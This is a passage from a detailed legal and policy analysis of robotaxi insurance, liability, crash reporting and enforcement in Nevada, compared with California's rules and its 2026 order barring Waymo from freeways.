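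Ordinary cover adds little in the first two cases, but Waymo still has to show it to the DMV. If Waymo bought it as a separate policy that paid on top of the larger one, the loss above the minimum on the passenger trip would fall from $330,000 to $260,000. But one policy can probably satisfy both rules, in which case the ordinary minimum adds nothing. The DMV's regulations, as published by the Nevada Legislature, require a policy for the car's owner rather than one that insures a particular driver, which makes sense for a car without a driver.

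The $1.5 million rule applies while the car is on its way to pick up a rider, so an empty car is not always in the last row. On a busy night, a robotaxi might move between the second and third rows dozens of times, and a driver it hit could not tell from the outside which rule was in force at the time of the crash.

It is less clear which insurance minimum applied to Waymo's July rides for employees. The $5 million rule applied if the rides were tests, but if Waymo ran them under its operating certificate, the legal minimum may have been only the ordinary one, because a company that carries people without compensation is not acting as a network company. Waymo had applied for its permit in June, so it should already have filed a $1.5 million policy. Whether that policy covered the employees' rides would depend on its terms.

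These are minimums, and a company of Waymo's size may well carry far more insurance. It would also owe the full $1.83 million no matter how much its policy paid. The minimum matters more when the responsible company has few assets.

The Legislature would probably have to close the gap for waiting cars. The Authority's regulations already use the term "on call" to include cars waiting for requests, but only for matters such as parking near taxi stands. Extending the $1.5 million to the whole on-call period would go beyond the statute. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Adoption of regulations to authorize operation; requirements* (2013), the DMV had to set insurance requirements for both testing and operation. The current section no longer includes that duty.

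### Uber and Lyft drivers

Nevada's ride-hailing law also sets different insurance minimums for when a driver is on a trip and when the driver is waiting for one. Section 690B.470 of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires $1 million in coverage per crash during a trip. While a driver is logged in and waiting, it requires $50,000 for injuries to one person, $100,000 for injuries to two or more people and $25,000 for property damage.

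Nevada requires a robotaxi to carry more insurance than an Uber when it has a customer and less when it doesn't. If an Uber driver had caused the Flamingo Road crash during a trip, the minimum insurance would have left $830,000 uncovered, compared with $330,000 for the Waymo. If the driver had been waiting for a customer, the insurance would have paid $125,000, compared with $70,000 for a waiting Waymo.

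The first difference arose because the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 523* (2025) cut the ride-hailing minimum from $1.5 million to $1 million for claims arising on or after October 1, 2025, but did not change chapter 706B. The Nevada Division of Insurance's *TNC and Insurance FAQ* still gives the old figure for ride-hailing trips.

The cut was part of a settlement between Uber and the state's trial lawyers after a year-long fight over an Uber-backed ballot initiative to cap lawyers' fees, according to The Nevada Independent's *Uber, Nevada trial lawyers strike deal through bill to limit ridesharing company* (2025). Uber's lobbyist, John Griffin, said the new minimum would match that of 48 other states. Matthew Sharp, a former president of the trial lawyers' association, said the bill balanced public protection with Uber's interest in "affordable insurance". Both arguments apply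 whether or not a human is driving, so robotaxi companies could also use them to seek a lower minimum.

Nevada's ride-hailing law has separate rules for a third category, "monitored autonomous vehicles". Their providers must have $1 million in cover whenever they are operating one, including between trips. Under chapter 706B, a waiting robotaxi needs only the ordinary minimum. The difference is hard to explain and looks more like an oversight than a choice.

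Ride-hailing law also does more to help an injured person make a claim. The insurer must defend the driver and the company. In an investigation, companies and insurers must share when the driver logged in and out during the 12 hours before and after the crash. The provider of a monitored vehicle must ensure that the police and the other party learn whether the vehicle was on a trip, waiting or logged out. Chapter 706B has no equivalent, so the other driver might have to sue to find out whether Waymo had accepted a request, even though the amount of required cover depends on it.

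### Who is liable for a crash

Insurance provides money to pay a claim, but fault is determined separately. Waymo's insurer could accept that its policy covered the Flamingo Road crash and still argue that the other driver ran the light.

Nevada has no special rule that makes a robotaxi company automatically liable. NRS 482A.200 treats the automated driving system as performing a driver's physical acts, but does not specify who pays when it performs them badly. A 2012 DMV rule defines the operator as whoever switches the system on, but that definition applies only within the department's own regulations, so it is unlikely to make a passenger liable for starting the ride.

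An injured person would therefore rely mostly on general injury law. She could claim that Waymo was negligent, for example because it sent out a car with a dirty sensor, or bring a product liability claim that the driving software was defective. Waymo both develops the system and runs the service, so it is the obvious defendant under either claim. If someone were injured during an Uber ride in a Motional car, the two companies might blame each other.

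The 2025 act also ended ride-hailing companies' vicarious liability for their drivers, so a company is no longer liable for a driver's carelessness merely because that person drives for it. It remains liable for its own wrongdoing. This does little for Waymo because the protection is in the ride-hailing chapter and covers the acts of drivers and passengers. For the same reason, Uber may have less protection when it sends a customer a robotaxi than when it sends a human driver.

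### Cars that another company built

Waymo does not build its own vehicles, and NRS 482A.090 limits the original manufacturer's liability when a third party converts a car into an autonomous vehicle. The manufacturer is not liable for injuries from "a defect caused by the conversion", but it remains liable if the defect was "present in the vehicle as originally manufactured". Curt Augustine, also of the carmakers' alliance, told senators in 2013 that its members wanted no exemption for autonomous cars they produced themselves.

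The Jaguar I-Pace fits this section fairly well because Jaguar designed it for human drivers and Waymo added the driving system. Jaguar should be protected if Waymo's software fails to recognize a cyclist, but it could be liable if a brake part was faulty when the car left its factory, even though software was pressing the brakes. A brake that responds quickly enough for a human driver but too slowly for Waymo's software is a harder case. Jaguar would argue that the brake was sound until Waymo used it for a different purpose, and I think most courts would find that persuasive if the specifications were accurate.

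The section applies less clearly to the Ojai, which Zeekr bases on its own minivan. Zeekr could argue that Waymo converted the van by installing the driving system. An injured person could answer that Zeekr and Waymo made the vehicle together, and that nobody "converted" it because its manufacturer had built it to be driverless. The statute does not define conversion. If the section did not apply, Zeekr would lose this defense, but the injured person would still have to show that Zeekr was legally responsible for the defect.

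The section's second part could protect Waymo because it shields the developer of an automated driving system from liability for a defect that an "unauthorized third party" causes by modifying the system. Waymo could rely on this protection if a hacker altered the software and the car crashed. The injured person would reply that the security hole was itself a defect in the original system. If so, the protection would not apply. A repair shop working on Waymo's instructions would not be unauthorized, so the section would not protect Waymo from liability for the shop's mistakes.

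### The yearly review of the limits

NRS 706B.260 requires the Authority to decide whether the $1.5 million minimum is sufficient and to report its conclusion by December 1 each year. The Authority sends the report to the Legislative Commission in odd-numbered years and, in even-numbered years, to the director of the Legislative Counsel Bureau, who passes it to the Legislature. The review does not cover the $5 million required for testing.

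The Authority does not appear to have published any of these reports, so it is unclear what they concluded or whether it wrote one every year. Early reports would have had little to assess, since Nevada appears to have had no network companies before June 2025 (Zoox's permit is numbered AVNC 001).

The latest report was due on December 1, 2026, too early to include Waymo. The review relies on crash reports that each company files after its first six and twelve months, and Waymo's first is not due until March or April 2027. Zoox's could have been ready if the Authority counted the months from its interim permit. But the Authority must combine the figures so that no one can be identified, which is difficult when they may all come from one company.

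The figures may also make the minimum look more adequate than it is. They include the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries and for property damage. But serious injury claims often take years to settle, and a company's second report is due 13 months after it gets its permit, so early reports may miss those payments. The figures also leave out crashes that happen while a car is waiting for a request, when the required cover is lowest.

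If the Authority found the minimum too low, it could tell the Legislature but could not raise the figure itself. Neither the $1.5 million nor the $5 million rises with inflation. Uber and the trial lawyers, who would both have an interest in any change, verbally agreed in 2025 not to pursue bills against each other for six years, The Nevada Independent reported. Uber has since entered the robotaxi business, and it is unclear whether the agreement covers that business.

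## Crash reports, records and penalties

Nevada requires companies to report robotaxi crashes that happen during testing or passenger trips, and keeps the reports confidential. Most of what the public can learn about a particular Waymo crash in Las Vegas comes from a federal reporting order that is due to expire in April 2028. The state's penalties are small or hard to impose. The Nevada DMV can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation. The Authority can impose fines of up to $100,000 or suspend a permit, but only for willful and dangerous conduct unrelated to the driving technology law.

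| Report | Recipient | Deadline | Subject | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test crash | Nevada DMV | 10 business days after the crash | Any injury, or damage above $750 | None without the company's consent or a court order |
| Network company crash reports | The Authority | 7 and 13 months after the permit | Number of crashes and amounts paid | Combined figures only, in a report to legislators |
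| Yearly business report | The Authority | May 15 | Services, trips, revenue range and new products | None |
| Serious crash | NHTSA | 5 days after the company learns of it | Death, hospital treatment and similar outcomes | Most of the report |
| Lesser crash | NHTSA | 15th of the next month | Mainly damage above $1,000 | Most of the report |

### Crashes during testing

Under NRS 482A.095, whoever is responsible for testing an autonomous vehicle must report a crash "involving the testing" of that vehicle if it injures someone or causes damage estimated above $750. The DMV's regulations require the company to send a copy of the police report or, if the police did not write one, to fill in the department's crash form.

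This duty probably does not reach a car in commercial operation. Other sections of chapter 482A cover vehicles that are "tested or operated", but this one mentions only testing, which suggests the Legislature meant to leave out operation. The DMV's regulation also places the duty on the holder of a testing certificate. If a robotaxi company counted as always testing because it studies the data from every trip, each paid ride would also need the $5 million in security that testing requires. The DMV could not easily extend the duty by regulation, because the 2017 law bars it from adding requirements.

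General traffic law still applies to network companies, and it might fill part of the gap if it requires drivers to report crashes. But the automated driving system stands in only for a driver's "physical acts", and sending a form to the DMV is hard to count as one.

### The Authority's two crash reports

A network company must send the Authority two reports on crashes that happened while its cars were providing transportation services. Section 706B.260 of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires the reports to include the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries or deaths and, separately, for property damage.

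The first report covers the company's first six months of operation in Nevada and is due within seven months after the permit is issued. The second covers the first 12 months and is due within 13 months. If the Authority issued Waymo's permit between the August 20 vote and the September 14 launch, the first report is due between March 20 and April 14, 2027, and the second between September 20 and October 14, 2027. If it issued the permit on August 20, Waymo would have less than a week to prepare the first report after completing six months of public service.

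The section does not require a third report, so Waymo could grow from a few dozen cars to its limit of 1,000 in its second year without sending the Authority another crash count.

The two reports to the Authority also leave out any crash that happens while a Waymo in commercial operation is waiting for a request, even if the car hits a pedestrian. The DMV's testing rule does not cover such a crash either. Once the car has accepted a request, a crash belongs in the reports, even with nobody aboard.

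The reports contain little information about how the cars drove, even for the crashes they include. They do not have to include a crash's location or cause, or the distance the fleet traveled. If the payouts matched, ten crashes caused by the same software error would look the same as ten in which other drivers hit a stationary Waymo. The Authority collects the figures for the yearly insurance review, and they suit that purpose, but they are a poor way to find a dangerous fault.

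Waymo's draft order sets no crash-reporting deadline like the one in Tesla's interim permit, but Waymo must report material changes in its operational fitness, which might include a run of serious crashes.

### The yearly report and the three-year records

By May 15 each year, a network company must report on its Nevada business during the previous calendar year. An officer or other authorized person signs the report under oath. The regulations under chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes require a description of the company's services, the number of trips it arranged, its revenue range and any new products, but not crash figures.

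Waymo's first yearly report is due on May 15, 2027, and will cover its first three and a half months of public service. The Authority could use the trip count to estimate how often Waymo crashes, but the yearly report stops on December 31, while the first crash report runs into March. Both reports are confidential, so only the Authority could attempt the calculation.

The company's own records are much more useful. It must keep them for at least three years, and they must cover trips, vehicle inspections, complaints and how it resolved them, and every crash "or other incident" reported to it that involved a fully autonomous vehicle. This duty also applies outside passenger trips, so it covers the incident involving the pedestrian on Paradise Road. It can also cover a car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything.

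The statute lets the Authority inspect these records "only as necessary" to investigate complaints, and the company can withhold proprietary information. The regulation allows inspection or audit during business hours on any weekday, but it cannot override the narrower statute. A resident's complaint may therefore be the most practical way to get the Authority to look at a particular incident, though the records it obtains would still be confidential.

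Authority staff may also inspect a robotaxi while it is on call, but only to check its markings and decals. The regulation expressly bars them from using the inspection to check compliance with chapter 482A.

A company that suspends service for more than 48 consecutive hours must notify the Authority within 48 hours of the suspension's start. The Authority would therefore learn quickly of a citywide shutdown that long after a bad crash, but it might not receive the crash figures for months.

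### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 16, 2025, covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. It applies whether the car was being tested, carrying a passenger or waiting for one.

A company must report a crash within five calendar days of learning of it if any of these things happened:

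- Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment.
- A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- An air bag deployed.
- A vehicle needed towing.

The injured person can be someone outside the robotaxi, and the towed vehicle can be another car. The order also counts a robotaxi as involved if its driving allegedly contributed to a crash between other vehicles. If a Waymo stops suddenly and the two cars behind it collide, Waymo may have to report the crash even though its car touched neither of them.

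The company must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the month after it learns of them. This rule covers crashes with expected damage above $1,000, and those with less damage if the company's car struck another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved. For example, Waymo must report that one of its cars scraped a hotel's bollard on a public road even if the repair costs $200, but not that a taxi backed into a stopped Waymo and caused $600 in damage.

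Earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it often took several days to begin following up, and that most companies contacted it immediately about especially notable crashes anyway. It estimated that the revised order would cut companies' reporting work from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. The longer deadline seems a small loss for safety, since an investigator rarely needs the form on the first day. A later end date would matter more than a shorter deadline, because the order lasts three years from its issue on April 24, 2025, and Nevada has no public crash file to take its place if NHTSA doesn't renew or replace it.

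The federal penalties for poor reporting are much larger than Nevada's. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report filed 30 days late could cost a company as much as $836,220. The Nevada DMV's maximum fine for failing to report a test crash is $2,500 if the department treats the delay as one violation.

### What a Las Vegas resident can find out

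NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* provides the crash reports as downloadable files, updated monthly. The files include the company, vehicle model, month of the crash, road conditions and usually a narrative. NHTSA withholds personal information and the exact date. A company can ask it to also withhold the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

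NHTSA thinks most of this information should not be secret because the police and existing crash databases already make similar details widely available. That weakens the case for Nevada's blanket confidentiality. If Waymo reports a test crash to both agencies, a resident can read most of the federal report while the DMV keeps its copy secret.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal crash report from Las Vegas in July 2026, about two months before the public launch. According to Waymo, its car was slowing for a stop sign with its right turn signal on when an SUV approached from behind, moved right and hit it. The SUV then hit a utility pole, traveled backward and hit the Waymo again. The SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries, and its passenger with injuries of unknown severity.

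By Waymo's own account, its car did little wrong. NHTSA publishes companies' narratives as submitted, so they are not findings of fault. The narrative doesn't indicate whether anyone was in the Waymo, and the public version omits the street names. The Machine Record lists two different federal report numbers for the crash, so the original file is the better reference.

If the Waymo in the same crash was being tested, the company had to report the crash to the DMV within 10 business days because people were injured. If the car was running under its operating certificate, Waymo probably did not have to. Either way, the crash should not appear in Waymo's reports to the Authority, because it happened before Waymo had a permit.

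A later crash in Atlanta would have belonged in both the federal file and Waymo's first report to the Authority if it had happened on a paid trip in Las Vegas. According to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, in October a pickup truck going the wrong way on a one-way street turned, and its trailer struck a stopped Waymo. The Waymo's passenger went to the hospital with alleged minor injuries.

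It is unclear whether Waymo has reported any Las Vegas crash since September 14. The federal file is the best place to check. The Atlanta report shows that the file covered crashes into October by mid-November, so it should already include serious crashes from Waymo's first weeks of public service. A crash in late November might not appear yet.

A crash in the file would not show whether Waymo is safer than a human driver, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Zoox could have fewer crashes than Waymo in Las Vegas simply because it drove less.

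Waymo's September analysis supplies the mileage figures that the federal file lacks for five older markets. The 82% reduction in injury crashes it reports is substantial evidence about the company's driving. But the data ended in June 2026, before Waymo's driverless rides in Las Vegas began, so they can't establish how well the cars handle the Strip's crowds and resort driveways.

It may take a long time to establish a reliable crash rate for Waymo in Las Vegas. Fifty cars driving 150 miles a day would cover about 2.7 million miles in a year, roughly 1% of the distance in Waymo's analysis, so one or two injury crashes could change the rate considerably. Until then, residents can only look at individual crashes in Las Vegas and Waymo's average performance elsewhere.

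### Fines and suspensions

The Nevada DMV can fine a company up to $2,500 for violating chapter 482A or its regulations. Knowingly falsifying a document submitted to the DMV under the chapter is a gross misdemeanor.

Neither the chapter nor the regulations expressly allow the DMV to suspend a car's certificate of compliance or a company's testing certificate. The suspension power in the regulations covers only the licenses of independent certification facilities, which the DMV can suspend for up to 30 days, even before a hearing, if the public interest requires it. No rule in the chapter would automatically take robotaxis off the road if the facility that certified them were suspended.

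The DMV might try to use its general powers over vehicle registration instead. That would not help with test cars, which need no registration.

The Authority can impose larger penalties, but in fewer cases. Under NRS 706B.280, it may suspend or revoke a permit, impose a fine of up to $100,000 per violation, or do both. The company must have violated its permit, chapter 706B or the regulations, and the violation must be "willful" and endanger public safety "in a manner unrelated to the provisions of chapter 482A". When setting a fine, the Authority considers how serious the violation was and the company's size, past violations and efforts to fix the problem.

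If a company deliberately stopped answering the 24-hour emergency line the commissioners required, and firefighters could not get an empty car moved, the Authority would have a good case for a large fine. The violation would be willful and dangerous, and it would concern staffing more than driving technology.

A company that deliberately withheld its crash reports would be harder to punish. It would have broken the law, but withholding the reports might not endanger anyone in the sense the section requires. The chapter also rules out criminal penalties, so, read literally, it may leave the Authority with no penalty for ignoring the reporting duty.

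The Authority's regulations are broader than the statute. One lets it suspend or revoke a permit, after the required notice and hearing procedures, for failing to comply with any provision of the chapter. Another lets it suspend a permit for up to 60 days "at any time" for good cause, meaning any condition or event that "endangers or may endanger public safety". Neither rule requires willfulness or excludes matters related to chapter 482A.

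The Authority could defend the 60-day suspension as a temporary safety measure, separate from the statutory penalties. A company would answer that the Legislature set the conditions for suspending a permit and that the Authority cannot remove them by regulation. The company seems to have the better argument, particularly if the danger comes from its software.

The statute probably excludes bad driving from the grounds for suspending a permit. This weakens the reassurance that the Authority's chairman, Vaughn Hartung, gave in July that the Authority could suspend or revoke a permit later.

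### Who receives a traffic ticket

Waymo itself would most likely receive the ticket for a moving violation, because the 2017 definition of a driver excludes a passenger who starts the ride and a Waymo employee who starts the car remotely, but does not exclude a company.

It is unclear how police in Las Vegas deliver such a ticket when the car is empty. Waymo doesn't hold a driver's license, so it can't lose one for repeated violations as an ordinary driver can. Neither robotaxi chapter requires a company to report its tickets to the DMV or the Authority. The DMV's Jude Hurin told legislators in 2017 that the department collected citation reports from test cars, but the reporting section enacted that year mentions only crashes.

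### A fleet that keeps entering closed lanes

None of the crash-reporting duties would apply if a company's robotaxis drove into coned-off lanes in Las Vegas 40 times in a month without hitting anything. This scenario is realistic, given Waymo's recall over closed work zones. Regulators would have to learn about the problem from the police, road crews, the public or the company.

Police could stop an individual car and ticket the company, but a ticket would not correct the software. Clark County could keep the robotaxis off a road only by closing it to everyone.

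The DMV could argue that the cars were no longer capable of obeying traffic law, as their certification required. It could fine the company up to $100,000 if it treated each of the 40 entries as a separate violation of chapter 482A, or up to $2,500 if it treated the faulty software as one violation. The company could respond that, because of the drafting gap, the traffic-law requirement appears to apply only to cars with a human operator.

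Focal News reported in *California DMV Grounds Waymo Freeway Rides as Robotaxis Multiply in Southern Nevada* (2026) that California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Chapter 482A does not expressly give Nevada's DMV a comparable power.

The Authority would first need to identify a violation. NRS 706B.170 forbids a network company to connect a passenger to a car that does not comply with chapter 482A, and that provision seems to fit. The company's decision to keep sending out the same software after learning of the first few incidents might also count as willful. But arguing that the cars did not comply with chapter 482A would tie the danger to that chapter, so the Authority could not impose its statutory penalties.

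The Authority might have a stronger case if it argued that the cars had left the operating area described in the permit. The company would reply that recognizing a closed lane is a matter of driving technology, which the Authority is not allowed to regulate.

NHTSA has the clearest power to act. It can investigate the software as a possible safety defect even without a crash, and it can require a recall. NHTSA says the aim is to ensure that unsafe vehicles are "taken off public roads or remedied", so a recall can lead to a software update without stopping the whole fleet in the meantime.

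The 60-day suspension would be the Authority's best tool for an immediate stop within Nevada, despite its doubtful legal basis. The company might pause voluntarily instead of going to court. It would still need the Authority's permission to expand its service area.

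## How California's rules differ

California, like Nevada, divides robotaxi regulation between two agencies. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission authorizes companies to carry passengers and charge fares. Unlike Nevada's DMV, the California DMV can refuse or restrict a permit because of how a company's cars drive. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

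### Three permits for the car

A company needs one California DMV permit to test with a safety driver, another to test with nobody in the driver's seat, and a third for deployment. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, deployment includes carrying passengers for a fee, so paid rides cannot count as testing, though free rides for a company's own employees can. The line between testing and deployment is less clear in Nevada, where the law does not define testing.

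California issued its first rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and for driverless cars in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The current rules date from April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they require a company to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy ordinary-sized cars. The 2018 rules did not require this sequence.

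The application must include a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. It must cover what happens when a component fails, as well as the "safety of the intended function", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as misjudging a gap in traffic. Nevada's minimal risk requirement doesn't cover that kind of misjudgment.

The company also submits its test mileage and a year of crash reports, hard-braking events and breakdowns in traffic. The California DMV can consult outside experts. It approves the application only if the company's testing convinces the agency that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury".

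California still relies partly on self-certification. The company certifies that its system is designed to obey traffic law and that its cars are safe to deploy, and the rules do not require a state examiner to ride in one. But Nevada's testing form has no space for test results.

A company that already has a deployment permit must apply again to add a new area, a new type of road or another vehicle model. It must also apply to extend its operating hours, remove a weather restriction, or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. Each application requires an updated safety case, 25,000 more test miles and a fee of $3,275. One agency therefore reviews both the service area and the software. In Nevada, the Authority approves changes to a service, but its power to judge the technology behind them is doubtful.

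### The approval for 18 counties

Waymo received permission in August 2026 to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties. ABC7's *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026) and CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* reported the company's announcement of the approval on August 14. CNMO科技's *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (2026) names each county. The twelve in the north are Alameda, Contra Costa, Marin, Napa, Sacramento, San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara, Santa Cruz, Solano, Sonoma and Yolo. The six in the south are Los Angeles, Orange, Riverside, San Bernardino, San Diego and Ventura.

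Waymo applied to operate on roads of every speed limit, including freeways, at all hours and in rain, fog and hail. The main exception was widespread snow or ice. Waymo could use both the Jaguar I-Pace and the Ojai.

Waymo had applied on January 28. According to CNMO科技, the Commission suspended its review until as late as September 25 and asked how Waymo would handle children riding alone and sudden interruptions such as a power cut. Waymo replied in May, and the approval came six weeks before September 25.

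The question about power cuts very likely arose from a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. According to the California State Assembly paper, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

California and Nevada have treated Tesla differently. In March 2026, a senior Commission official said Tesla was not running an autonomous vehicle service in California. Its cars there had human safety drivers, and it held the kind of permit limousine companies use, CNMO科技 reported. Five months later, Nevada's commissioners approved 5,000 Tesla robotaxis.

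### San Diego and Las Vegas

Waymo opened in San Diego 13 days before Las Vegas, so the two cities offer a fairly direct comparison.

| Step | San Diego | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| State approval of the cars | Area approved in 2025 | Certificates issued on unpublished dates |
| Application to carry paying passengers | January 28, 2026 | June 8, 2026 |
| Approval | August 14, after 198 days | August 20, after 73 days |
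| First public riders | September 1 | September 14 |
| Open to anyone with the app | October 14 | Not by October 21 |

Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the California DMV had already approved the same areas in 2025. Waymo therefore obtained that approval under the older rules, without the 25,000 test miles and updated safety case now required for a new area.

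*Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported on August 21 that Waymo had final approval to start in San Diego. That approval was probably the Commission's decision from the week before, since no account mentions a separate city permit.

Based on these dates, California took nearly three times as long as Nevada to approve paid rides. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, whose decision covered 18 counties while the Authority's covered one. It is also a poor measure of how long riders had to wait. *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego* (Aere, 2026) reported that in early July Waymo was only about to start driving there with nobody at the wheel. By then its application had been pending for more than five months. Even if the Commission had approved it in April, Waymo would still have had to finish preparing the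 cars.

On the same day in July, Waymo announced that it was ending its use of specialists in San Diego and Las Vegas, and it admitted the first public riders in each city within ten weeks. San Diego then opened faster, although California's rules are stricter. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) described a gradual opening in San Diego, where people had signed up in advance, as they had in Las Vegas. Six weeks later anyone in San Diego could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), while Waymo was still admitting riders in stages in Las Vegas. Waymo's supply of cars or its choice of markets probably explains the difference better than either state's law.

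### What cities and the police can do

California's cities can't easily keep robotaxis out. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service across the city, citing 911 calls about erratic driving and cars blocking traffic, some of them for hours. Waymo now carries paying passengers in San Francisco.

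Before deploying in California, a company must send local governments its operational design domain, a list of the public roads it will use, its start date and operating hours, and a contact's name. Neither Nevada's chapter 706B nor the Authority's conditions for Waymo required the company to send Clark County equivalent information.

California's local emergency officials can order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area, a power Clark County lacks. They send the company an electronic "geofencing" message marking the area, and the company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes. Since July 1, 2026, companies have also had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Their staff must be able to immobilize a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.

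On the same date, police gained a way to report traffic violations by autonomous vehicles. California traffic law had assumed a human driver, so officers had nobody to ticket for a moving violation when a car drove itself. In September 2025, according to AutoSpies, an officer in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and could not cite it. Officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" that records the alleged violation, time, place and license plate. The company must send the notice to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.

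*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes the notices as closing an enforcement gap, but they close it only partly because a notice carries no set fine. In Nevada, Waymo itself would most likely receive an ordinary ticket. A California notice may matter more in the long run because it brings the violation to the attention of the agency that can restrict the company's permit.

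After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and the California DMV relies on the company to pass it on. The California State Assembly paper raises this weakness but states it too broadly. If an officer issues a notice without stopping the car, the DMV regulation requires the officer to send copies to both the department and the company. The paper also gives January 1, 2026 as the starting date, while the regulation gives July 1.

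### Insurance

California, like Nevada, requires $5 million in security for testing, as Autoblog (2014) reported when the first rules came out. The deployment rules use the testing rules' standards for insurance policies, bonds and self-insurance, so the same amount appears to apply to a paid service. A company must provide security for deployment in addition to its security for testing, and the car's owner must still meet the state's ordinary minimum.

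California's $5 million deployment security covers crashes that a company's cars cause, whether or not anyone is riding in them, while Nevada's minimum drops when a robotaxi is waiting for a request. In San Diego, the security would pay the whole $1.83 million loss from the Flamingo Road example even if the Waymo was waiting empty, unless earlier judgments had used it up. Nevada's $1.5 million has the advantage of applying separately to each crash.

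### Crash and mileage reports

A company with a deployment permit must give the California DMV its full federal crash report for every reportable crash in the state, by the federal deadlines. If NHTSA rescinds its reporting order, California's requirement continues on the same terms, while Nevada has no state requirement to replace the order. The California DMV can also request video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash.

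Every quarter, the company must report how many miles each car drove itself. Nevada never collects this figure.

Companies must also include "immobilizations" in their quarterly reports, meaning cases in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away. They must report how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. The department had previously learned of these events from social media and the news. Nevada does not require companies to report them routinely.

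For test cars, companies must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. Sudden stops matter because other drivers often hit autonomous cars from behind. A study cited in the Assembly paper found that 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

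Californians can learn more from state data than Nevadans can. The reporting sections of California's deployment rules don't make the reports confidential, though they don't require the department to publish them either. The Assembly paper gives figures that Nevada would keep secret. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 through the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Nearly half the distance was driven without a rider, and Nevada's crash-reporting rules would not cover part of it.

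### The freeway order of November 11, 2026

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones began months before the order. On May 18, 2026, its cars drove into active work zones in California. Waymo paused freeway rides and filed a federal recall in June that described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

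On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280, a maneuver in which highway patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Potter reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, and a video of this spread widely.

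Five days later, the California DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Jonathan Groveman, a department spokesperson, attributed the decision to "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). He told KQED that the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that had followed the May events (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The public did not learn of the order until November 17.

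Groveman called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The published statements cite no regulation, but the phrase matches wording in two sections of the April rules. Section 228.22 allows an immediate restriction on roads, hours, weather or fleet size, although it refers to a hazard from "testing" despite being in the deployment rules. Section 228.24 fits a commercial service better, because it allows an immediate restriction when "the deployment of autonomous vehicles" poses an imminent hazard.

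Before April, the California DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. If Waymo's cars had a problem only on freeways, the department would have had to stop the whole service, negotiate a voluntary limit or do nothing. With its new power, it could bar the cars from freeways and still allow them on city streets. Nevada's DMV has no comparable express power.

Waymo had five days after receiving the order to request a hearing, which the department would then have had to hold within 21 days. A request would not have suspended the restriction, and it is unclear whether Waymo made one. The company said that it was working with the department to resume and that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after a recall over the same kind of mistake.

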